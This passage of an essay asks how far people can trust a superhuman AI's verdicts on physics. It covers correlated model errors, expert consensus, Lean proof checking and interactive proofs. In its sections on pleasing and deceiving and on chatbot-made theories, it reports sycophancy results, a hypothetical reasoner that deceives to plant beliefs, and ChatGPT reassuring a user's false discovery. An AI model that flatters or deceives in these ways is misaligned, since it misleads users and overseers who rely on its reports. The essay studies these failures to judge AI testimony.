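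According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed argues that even witnesses who have not conspired lack the independence Babbage needed. Ahmed concedes that enough of them could still succeed if each new witness kept adding something. Millican adds that the witnesses must be known to be independent. Independence would be hard to establish for models that have learned from many of the same books and papers.

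Measurements suggest that different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, did so more than 99 percent of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

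Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. If the official answer is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions both this possibility and shared misconceptions as explanations. In a small sample of 46 difficult questions, it found that GPT and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer and were both highly confident when they did.

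Voting can even hide the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the votes did not show which one. A loophole reported by only one model out of 15 might still be real.

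A model's later reasoning may not be independent of its first impression either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used conservation of expected evidence to test this. If a model weighs arguments properly, nobody should be able to predict from its first opinion which way its reasoning will move it. The researchers had another model estimate how confident each answer sounded before and after a step of reasoning, then fitted the line

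change in confidence = M × initial confidence + a constant.

M would be zero for an ideal reasoner. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups where models reasoned step by step, which means the models tended to move further towards what they already believed. M averaged 0.04 for forecasts of real events and 0.10 for disputed questions of opinion, and on the forecasts, higher values went with lower accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old by now, but the test would work on any later model. If a model's first impression comes from textbooks and its reasoning mostly reinforces that impression, its long explanation of why something is impossible adds little evidence beyond what the textbooks already provide.

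### Pleasing, selecting and deceiving

A physicist who asks a model for a loophole also tells it which answer they want. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user's mistakes. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, measured it by altering 504 mathematics competition problems so that they asked for proofs of false statements. One problem originally asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version asked for a proof that all its roots are real. The best model, GPT-5, "proved" the false statement 29 percent of the time. On problems that called for a written proof, the rate was 21.5 percent when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 percent when it could not.

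*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder version, for which the researchers took 87 statements from recent research papers and altered them to make them false. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72 percent of the time. The next best model, GPT-5.4, did so 38 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so less than 5 percent of the time.

If a model responded to requests for loopholes as GPT-5.5 responded to these statements, it would report a loophole in about 28 percent of the cases where none existed. Even if it found every real one, its likelihood ratio would be only about 3.5, and its report would raise a 5 percent chance of a loophole to 16 percent instead of 98. A report from a model as compliant as Claude Opus 4.6 would barely raise the chance at all. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking whether a loophole exists without saying which answer they hope for. Petrov and colleagues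 found that better instructions and extra training also reduced false proofs, though neither eliminated them.

A reliable model's answers can also mislead the public if its owners publish only the most exciting ones. Suppose a company asks a reasoner about 1,000 correct verdicts of impossibility, and the reasoner is right 99.9 percent of the time. It has a 63 percent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one. If the company announces only that rejection, readers will think they are looking at a rare event.

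The First Proof project showed how much a full record of successes and failures can matter. Mathematicians published ten research problems for which they had unreleased proofs. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI's model seemed to solve five and Google's six, with some disagreement about one of Google's. Both companies posted answers to all ten. If they had posted only the successes, each model's record would have looked perfect. It was also unclear how much help people had given the models, although Google said there had been none. For the next round, the organisers planned to run the models themselves.

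The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Students make mistakes too, Litt said, but they aren't trying to, whereas "the models are not very honest". Whether or not the errors are deliberate, those that look like sound reasoning are harder to catch, so a reader's failure to find one is weaker evidence that the proof is correct.

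A superior reasoner might deceive people, and better reasoning would not make its word more reliable if it did. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it wants people to believe in a loophole and would report one whether or not it existed. If it is otherwise right 99.9 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio for its report falls from about 1,000 to 91. Even if it never made an honest mistake, the ratio could not exceed 100, or 10 if the chance of deception were 10 percent.

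Hume wanted witnesses with enough learning to avoid being deceived and enough integrity to be above suspicion of deceiving others. A superior reasoner would meet the first requirement by definition, but not necessarily the second. Hume also wanted witnesses to have a reputation to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Leland's 1755 reply that people with knowledge and a high reputation are also better placed to spread a falsehood. Similarly, a machine that had been right about everything people could check would be in an excellent position to mislead them about claims they couldn't check.

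### Objections to the numbers

The conclusions here do not depend on exact probabilities, which matters because nobody can measure the chance that energy conservation fails by counting universes. If the chance that a law fails in its tested regime is below one in 10 million, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 leaves it below one in 10,000. If the chance of a loophole is between 1 and 20 percent, the same ratio raises it to between 91 and 99.6 percent. Some philosophers doubt that calculations like these mean anything. William Vanderburgh argues that numerical probabilities rarely apply outside games of chance and similar cases, and that Hume was only showing how high the bar for a miracle should be. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who gives up mathematics altogether also loses one of the obvious ways to show that Hume's argument works.

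A stubborn person could protect any belief by putting the chance that it is wrong at one in a billion, so a number that small needs a justification that does not depend on how the dispute turns out. Energy conservation has such a justification because many kinds of measurement support it. Parity conservation in beta decay had no such support in 1955, so one in a billion would have been unreasonable even then. The figure also has to include the chance that the argument for impossibility is itself flawed.

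A similar objection applies to the likelihood ratio. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn objected to averaging a witness's credibility over everything the witness has said, because people are more reliable on some subjects than on others. A reasoner might be right about 99.9 percent of textbook problems and still be much less reliable about physics that nobody has worked out. GPT-5's results support Venn's point, since it accepted false statements more than twice as often when the original problem was too hard for it. The best guide is a reasoner's record on questions of similar difficulty that people have since settled. Without such a record, a ratio of 1,000 is only a guess, and probably too high.

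Finally, the philosopher Alan Hájek objects that if we follow Hume in doubting whatever is unlike our past experience, we should be just as sceptical of every spectacular scientific discovery, which would be absurd. This is a good objection to a rule that rejects all surprising reports, but the calculation with odds lets further evidence outweigh initial doubt. Scientists rarely ask anyone to accept a major discovery on one person's word, and a superior reasoner that claimed a law had failed could likewise describe an experiment that would show it.

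## When expert consensus is strong evidence and when it is not

A physicist may have good reason to think a well-tested law has only a one in a billion chance of failing. Most other people have no estimate of their own and must rely on the experts. That makes sense only if the experts would probably have discovered any mistake by now.

Experts are more likely to have found any mistake in a shared view if they reached it independently, used methods different enough that one blind spot could not affect them all, and had something to gain by finding one. Their agreement on conservation of energy is strong evidence because people have tested it by very different methods, and anyone who showed that it fails would become famous. Most physicists took von Neumann's proof against hidden variables on trust, so their agreement about it was weak evidence.

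### How a layperson can judge experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice can't judge their technical claims directly, but Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence the novice can use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, whether either has a reason to be biased, and how often each has been right before.

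Someone who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater knowledge, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that a person is good at debating.

Counting the experts on each side can also mislead. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Goldman shows that when one expert, X, believes a claim H, the agreement of a second expert, Y, supports H further only if

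P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false).

If a colleague, Y, would agree with X 80 percent of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. If Y would agree 95 percent of the time when X is right and 19 percent of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by five. Y's agreement could be this informative if Y did a separate experiment or checked X's reasoning for faults before accepting it. Most physicists learnt conservation of energy from textbooks and have never tried to test it. The evidence for it comes from those who have tested it and from the many others whose work would have gone wrong if the law were false.

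A novice can often discover an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders find it much harder to see a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

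Goldman thinks that experts' past records may be the best guide to whether to trust them. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. Astronomers have an excellent record on eclipses, which is a good reason to trust them about gravity in the solar system. Nobody has such a record on quantum gravity, so success with eclipses is a poor reason to trust anyone's opinion about it.

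Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases as novices. This is a serious reason to doubt a physicist's guess at when someone will detect a graviton. It matters less for conservation of energy, which physicists accept because of measurements that others can repeat. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether novices can reliably reach a better-justified judgement when experts disagree. Novices may have to leave such questions open, but experts agree that perpetual motion is impossible.

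### Theories nobody has thought of

Even honest and independent experts can all overlook the same possibility. The philosopher Kyle Stanford based his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) on this problem. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its competitors. This method, called eliminative inference, fails if they never considered the true theory. The physicist Pierre Duhem raised an earlier version of the worry: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*).

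Suppose physicists give one theory a credence of 50 percent and its only known rival 40 percent, leaving 10 percent for theories nobody has thought of. An experiment then rules out the rival. If the result was as likely under the unknown theories as under the favourite, credence in the favourite should rise to 83 percent and credence in the unknown theories to 17 percent. Physicists who had given the unknown theories no credence would now be certain of the favourite.

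Stanford argues that this is a real danger because it has happened so often. According to Votsis's summary in a review, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. For example, nobody in the eighteenth century thought of general relativity, although it would have fitted the measurements of the time as well as Newton's theory did.

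The *Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford takes his historical examples from biology, whereas philosophers have usually argued about such questions using physics. One example is Charles Darwin's theory that all parts of the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and carry traits to the next generation. Biologists in Darwin's time had few precise measurements for testing a theory of heredity, so their record may be a poor guide to how often physicists miss something.

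Physicists may call something impossible because they haven't imagined a theory that allows it. A superhuman AI might find one that also fits every existing measurement, and physicists should then become less confident in their verdict. If the AI searched far more widely than people can and found no such theory, they should become more confident, though the AI might have blind spots of its own.

Any new theory would still have to agree with the old measurements, as general relativity did. Stanford's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt physicists' claims about what the world is made of than their predictions in a tested regime.

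### Science that should last

People who doubt that scientific knowledge lasts like to quote the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1903 that scientists had already discovered all the more important laws of physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, replies that people can nevertheless identify many claims that will last as long as science does. He proposes two criteria:

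- At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call the claim an established fact, without hedging.
- Those scientists form a large, international community with diverse perspectives.

According to Vickers, no claim that met both criteria has ever been overturned. He advises people to rely on these criteria instead of weighing the scientific evidence themselves.

*Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* supports this with cases in which scientists reached a firm consensus before they had instruments that could check it directly. Geologists agreed that continents drift before anyone could measure the movement as it happened, and chemists agreed that the benzene molecule is a ring before microscopes could show it. According to the paper, the consensus proved right in every such case, so people should also trust a firm consensus about things that no instrument can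 yet show.

Vickers also answers Stanford in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), with examples such as the fact that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. Even philosophers who doubt that science reveals the truth about unobservable things mostly accept these examples, some because they see no plausible alternative that anyone could have missed.

Whether conservation of energy meets the criteria depends on how it is worded. Physicists, chemists and engineers around the world would agree without hedging that no machine can keep putting out more energy than it takes in. Many cosmologists would not say the same about the total energy of the universe. As space expands, it stretches the light passing through it, and each particle of light left over from the early universe now has about 1/1,100 of the energy it started with. Physicists have no generally accepted way to define a total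 energy in general relativity that makes up for this loss. The loss doesn't make a perpetual-motion machine possible, because the expansion of space has no noticeable effect at the scale of a machine.

Richard Smalley's claim that molecular assemblers cannot work fails the first criterion, because chemists never came close to 95 percent agreement on it. If a superhuman AI concluded that assemblers are possible, it would be taking a side in an open dispute, so nobody could dismiss its answer by appealing to consensus.

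Newton's law of gravity is a harder case for Vickers. In 1850 nearly every astronomer would have called it an established fact, yet it is only approximately true. Parity conservation, which most physicists accepted until 1956, may be another exception. Vickers could reply that the astronomers of 1850 were too few or too alike to meet his second criterion, but nobody polled them, and "diverse" is so vague that he could use it to exclude almost any failure afterwards.

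A better reply is that Newton's law has lasted as an approximation. Astronomers in 1850 were right that it predicts the planets' positions very accurately, and wrong only to think it exact. Most of Vickers's examples are particular facts, such as the shape of the Milky Way, rather than exact laws that are supposed to hold everywhere. His criteria are more convincing for a law if the claim states how accurately and under what conditions the law has been tested.

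### Whether to defer by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that people should ask what experts would gain by being right before deferring to them. Traders can make money by correcting a mispriced share, so an outsider has little hope of spotting one. The governors of the Bank of Japan had no such incentive to correct a mistake in their policy. Yudkowsky therefore felt free to side with economists who thought the bank was creating too little money, and he considered this view vindicated when the economy improved after the bank changed course.

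In another of his examples, his wife had winter depression and the usual light box did not help, so he filled their apartment with far more lamps. He had found no study of such bright light, but he did not assume that researchers had tried it and failed. The lamps seemed to work, though one patient is weak evidence for a treatment.

Gregory Lewis, in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), takes the opposite view. Lewis advises people to treat their own opinion as one among many, and to believe whatever they would conclude from a survey of the relevant experts if they had no opinion of their own. Philosophers often defend this modesty with the example of two friends who are equally good at arithmetic and split a restaurant bill. If they get different answers, neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake.

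Yudkowsky objects that modesty makes people who have good reasons behave like people who only think they do. A dreamer may wrongly believe that he is awake, but that doesn't mean people who are awake should doubt it. This is true, but it doesn't help people tell which group they are in, and inventors of perpetual-motion machines also feel that they have good reasons. Modesty would have saved those inventors a great deal of time, but if everyone had followed it strictly, Lee and Yang might not have questioned parity conservation.

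The two approaches agree on well-tested laws. Someone who found a way to get energy from nothing could become as rich as any trader, so by Yudkowsky's standard an outsider should not expect to find one. The approaches differ more on claims like the one that gravitons could not be detected. Few people had much to gain by challenging that claim, so Yudkowsky's standard would have allowed an outsider more doubt.

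Modesty could also lead people to side with a machine against the experts. If the machine had a better record than physicists on hard questions that people had since settled, it would be the leading expert, and Lewis's advice would be to give its opinion more weight than the physicists'. People would still have to judge that record, which brings back Goldman's problem.

### Measuring experts' mistakes

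A consensus that many people have tested is much more reliable than one expert's calculation. Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems to test AI models. Correcting the answer key raised GPT-6 Astra's score from nearly 90 percent to 49 out of 50, which implies that about four or five of the experts' own answers contained subtle errors.

To create problems for the test in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), many contributors changed a calculation from one of their recent papers enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem moved a black-hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took Raju, who had worked on the original, about a day. Each model had one attempt without hints, and the researchers compared its final numbers with the experts'.

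With web access, Astra solved 49 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best of the models with downloadable weights, solved 27. The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Without web access, Astra solved 46 and wrongly called two of the others impossible, so even a model that calculates this well can be wrong about what is impossible.

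An error rate of nearly one in ten is far above the rate Ord and colleagues cite for flawed biomedical papers. But the contributors had not prepared these solutions for publication and had probably checked them less carefully than they would check a paper. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Understanding AI that one of the wrong answers was his. He now gives Astra one of his old papers each day and gets comments on almost every one.

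Goldman's advice about interests applies to these tests. OpenAI gives Karch a free ChatGPT subscription, and Anthropic gives the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz free use of its models. One of the two coordinators of TheoPhysEval works at Google DeepMind, but the Google model in the test came third, so that connection can hardly explain the result.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team led from Yale, found even more mistakes in published tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they asked physicists to review 250 answers from GPT-5.6-Sol that four widely used benchmarks had marked wrong. In 143 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. The model made a real physics error in only 12. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18,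 which is equal. One question asked for the ratio of two quantities that can never be negative, and its official answer was −√2.

These figures do not mean that the model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, because the reviewers looked only at rejected answers and would have missed any wrong answer that the benchmarks had accepted. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6-Sol still averaged only 79 percent. The reviewers' judgements were also uncertain. They saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. When two people reviewed the same case, they disagreed 29 percent of the time, and a third reviewer decided. Including two more benchmarks, which the team audited differently, brings the total to 19 model errors in 308 cases.

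Some of the remaining errors resemble the ones that have undermined impossibility verdicts. One question concerned a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, the model applied a correct rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. But the rule describes the fragments at a single moment, and they can land at different times. Like von Neumann's readers, the model failed to check whether the conditions for applying a result were met.

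### Calculations and laws

A perfect score on these tests would show that a model knows what conservation of energy implies. The score would be the same even if the law failed somewhere nobody has looked, because the official answers are also based on the law.

The tests also reveal little about whether a model's reasoning is sound, since most check only the final answer. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to reproduce published derivations and extend them to new conditions, warns that a correct number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid. A wrong step may leave one number unchanged but still invalidate a proof that something is impossible.

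Chandra and colleagues say physicists mainly try to build theories of the world, then have to ask good questions about them and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, current models often choose dull problems and are poor at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any by September 2026, though similar agents had succeeded in mathematics. John Sous, one of the Yale team's leaders, said in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* that AI would do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He called building a model to explain something confusing "very artistic".

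Better calculation can still affect how much people should trust a law. Physicists test laws by comparing predictions with measurements, and an error in a prediction can hide a real disagreement or create a false one. A model that checked thousands of old papers might find errors of both kinds. Models are also starting to collect data. At Yale, Claude controls the laser pulses in an experiment on rubidium atoms and can do in a night the work that would take a human a week.

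### Claims to have overturned physics

Claims to have overturned physics have always been wrong far more often than right. In March 1989 two respected chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a jar of heavy water. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the result, and within months most physicists had rejected it. People without scientific credentials have regularly sent physicists new theories for much longer.

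Chatbots have made these theories easier to produce and more convincing to their authors. In August 2025 The New York Times described the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which had taken no part in the conversation and told him it was almost certainly false.

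Professional physicists can also be misled. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the respected journal Physics Letters B had published an article based on an idea from GPT-5. According to Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Jonathan Oppenheim examined the paper and took a while to realise that it was nonsense. Oppenheim expects many more papers to get past reviewers "because they look technically correct". In a comment on the post, Sabine Hossenfelder called the word "nonsense" somewhat harsh and said that GPT had become quite good at physics but still lacked originality. Another reader defended the word, saying that the paper used a test for something other than what it claimed to show.

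Fluent technical writing used to be a useful sign that an author had studied the subject. Suppose that one in 10,000 papers claiming to overturn a law of physics is right, and that 90 percent of the right ones look professional but only 1 percent of the wrong ones do. A professional-looking paper then has about a one in 110 chance of being right. If chatbots make half of the wrong papers look professional, the chance falls to about one in 5,600. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. Readers now have to rely more on evidence a chatbot can't easily supply, such as a successful prediction or an independent check.

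Such checks are becoming scarcer relative to the number of papers. Understanding AI reports that physicists posted about 30 percent more papers on high-energy theory to the field's main online archive from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent. Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers are badly written but probably sound, though nobody has time to read them all and find out.

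One of the main reasons to trust a result that experts accept is that it has survived their attempts to find mistakes. But a paper can also go a year without being refuted because nobody has read it. The physicist Aron Wall says he usually finds papers because somebody tells him about them. This saves him time, but if most physicists did the same, they would tend to read the same papers, and a correct argument from an unknown author or an AI might go unnoticed, as Grete Hermann's did.

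## How people can check reasoning they could not have produced

A computer can check an argument of any length once someone has written it in a formal language. People would need such checks to use a superhuman AI's reasoning, because many of its arguments would be too long or too difficult for them to follow.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, the proof checker that accepted Craig's work on the Standard Model, treats a proof as a kind of program. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* traces this to a correspondence between logic and computing, in which a statement is a type of data and a proof is a program that produces data of that type. For example, the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is a program that takes whole numbers m and n, with evidence that the even numbers are a = 2m and b = 2n, and returns m + n, with evidence that a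 + b = 2(m + n). If the program returns data of the required type for every input, the statement is true.

Most of Lean's code translates what people or AI models write into a very simple logical language. A small part, the kernel, then checks every step of the result. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted program checking proofs that nobody has to trust. This suits AI well, because the kernel applies the same rules to every step even if the model that wrote the proof is careless or dishonest.

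Checking a proof used to be slow. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts how Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the tightest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was only 99 percent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into the proof checker Lean, but in 2026 an AI did it in 11 days.

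The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far this can go. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found it with Claude, released about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November 2026 and no conventional proof. A day later the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it. Its statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces, gives four reasons:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
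2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the Mathlib statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last point matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

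### What the checker leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. They can also redefine addition so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

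A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the argument in an accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

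They found a similar mismatch in one of OpenAI's best-known results, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion that the company announced in September 2026. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function. The closest estimate in the Lean code needs five because it reaches its bound by a different route. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem but can't assume that every step in the paper is correct.

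Sometimes people disagree about which statement needed to be proved, as Peter Woit and the committee of physicists did over the Yang–Mills proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes certain properties of the theory. He thinks OpenAI gave only that weak kind. Running Lean again would not settle this, because the dispute is about what the problem requires.

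To check a company's formal proof, people need the code as well as the company's description. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2 had given a "formal proof" of the gluon formula, but Huschenbeth (2026) noted in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics* that OpenAI did not say what this proof was or which language it was written in.

### Limits that experts guessed wrong

In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved a limit on computation that many experts had not expected. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, called matrices, produces n² numbers, so it takes at least about n² steps. The textbook method takes about n³. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. Many expected it to reach 2 eventually. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) observed that opinions on this depended on a sense of how the world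 should be.

The exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes a trillion steps and the best possible method takes a billion. Many had hoped for 100 million. In October, OpenAI had published a method whose exponent approaches 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes how the new proof rules out anything better. The proof starts with circuits that check lists for repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could repeatedly compress many such circuits into one, until the result was smaller than any circuit for that task can be.

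In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had announced a proof that the exponent is 2. The two results cannot both be right, and Lean has checked OpenAI's exponent, so people can know that Sun's argument must contain a mistake without finding it. They still have to read the Lean statement carefully. Kasanmascheff says it covers methods that use division, while *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) says it does not. This difference hardly matters for the real numbers, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower the exponent there.

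OpenAI has also challenged the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to set n switches to satisfy a list of simple constraints must grow exponentially with n in the worst cases. Hindustan Times reports that researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true when OpenAI released a disproof in October. Experts had been too optimistic about matrices and were too pessimistic about this problem, and they had no proof for their view in either case.

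OpenAI's largest release shows how errors can get through without a proof checker. On 6 October it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also corrected 14 more manuscripts.

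According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, whereas a human reader can easily miss a wrong sign. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but told Scientific American that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that Lean has not checked.

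### How a weak verifier can question a stronger prover

A proof checker needs the whole proof in writing. In the 1980s computer scientists discovered that someone can become convinced of a mathematical fact by asking random questions, without seeing a complete proof. The person asking, called the verifier, has limited time. The prover, who answers, may be able to compute anything computable and may lie.

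Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, her friend can always tell. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So after 20 right answers, she has good reason to believe the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

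The same trick can show that something does not exist. Two networks of 50 points are essentially the same if some relabelling of the points turns one into the other, but there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ relabellings to try. The verifier repeatedly picks one of the networks in secret, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which network it was. A prover who answers correctly every time has shown, beyond reasonable doubt, that no relabelling turns one network into the other.

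A more powerful method, called the sum-check protocol, turns a question about possibilities into arithmetic. Suppose three people who dislike one another have to sit at two tables, and no two of them may share one. This is obviously impossible, but the example is small enough to work through. Let x, y and z be 0 or 1 depending on each person's table. The expression x + y − 2xy is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same, so the product

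g = (x + y − 2xy)(y + z − 2yz)(z + x − 2zx)

is 1 for a seating plan that works and 0 for one that doesn't. The prover claims that g adds up to 0 over all eight plans.

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and z, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, 2x − 2x². The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 4, which turns the expression into −24. With x fixed at 4, the prover adds up g over z and sends −12 + 49y − 49y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are both −12, and they add up to −24 as they should.
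3. The verifier picks y = 2, which gives −110. The prover sends −80 + 260z − 210z², whose values at 0 and 1 are −80 and −30. These add up to −110.
4. The verifier picks z = 3, which gives −1,190, then puts 4, 2 and 3 into g directly. The product is (−10)(−7)(−17), which is also −1,190, so the verifier accepts the claim.

Nobody can sit at table 4, but the verifier uses numbers like this to catch a liar. A prover who gave a false total would have to send a false expression in step 1, because the true expression's values would not add up to that total. Two different expressions of this form can agree for at most two values of x. If the verifier chooses at random from a million numbers, the lie has at most two chances in a million of going unnoticed at that step. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false number in the next step, and the verifier's own calculation at the end exposes it.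 Over the three rounds, a liar has at most six chances in a million of succeeding.

With three people, it is easier to try all eight plans. With 300 people, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ plans, but the verifier would need only 300 rounds and one direct calculation. The prover would do almost all the computation, which might be too much even for a superior reasoner.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found the sum-check method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that these two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions for which a prover can demonstrate a yes answer to a fast verifier in this way. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

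PSPACE includes the question of which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A player with unlimited computing power could therefore convince a beginner that no strategy, even one nobody has thought of, would save the losing side. In this sense, a reasoner could show people that something is impossible even though they could never have worked it out themselves.

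Possible deception limits how strongly a reasoner's bare assertion can support a claim. If the chance of deception is 1 percent, the assertion's likelihood ratio is at most 100. Passing the seating test removes this limit. The ratio is then at least about 170,000 whatever the reasoner's motives, because a false claim would pass at most six times in a million.

### Questions that no proof can settle

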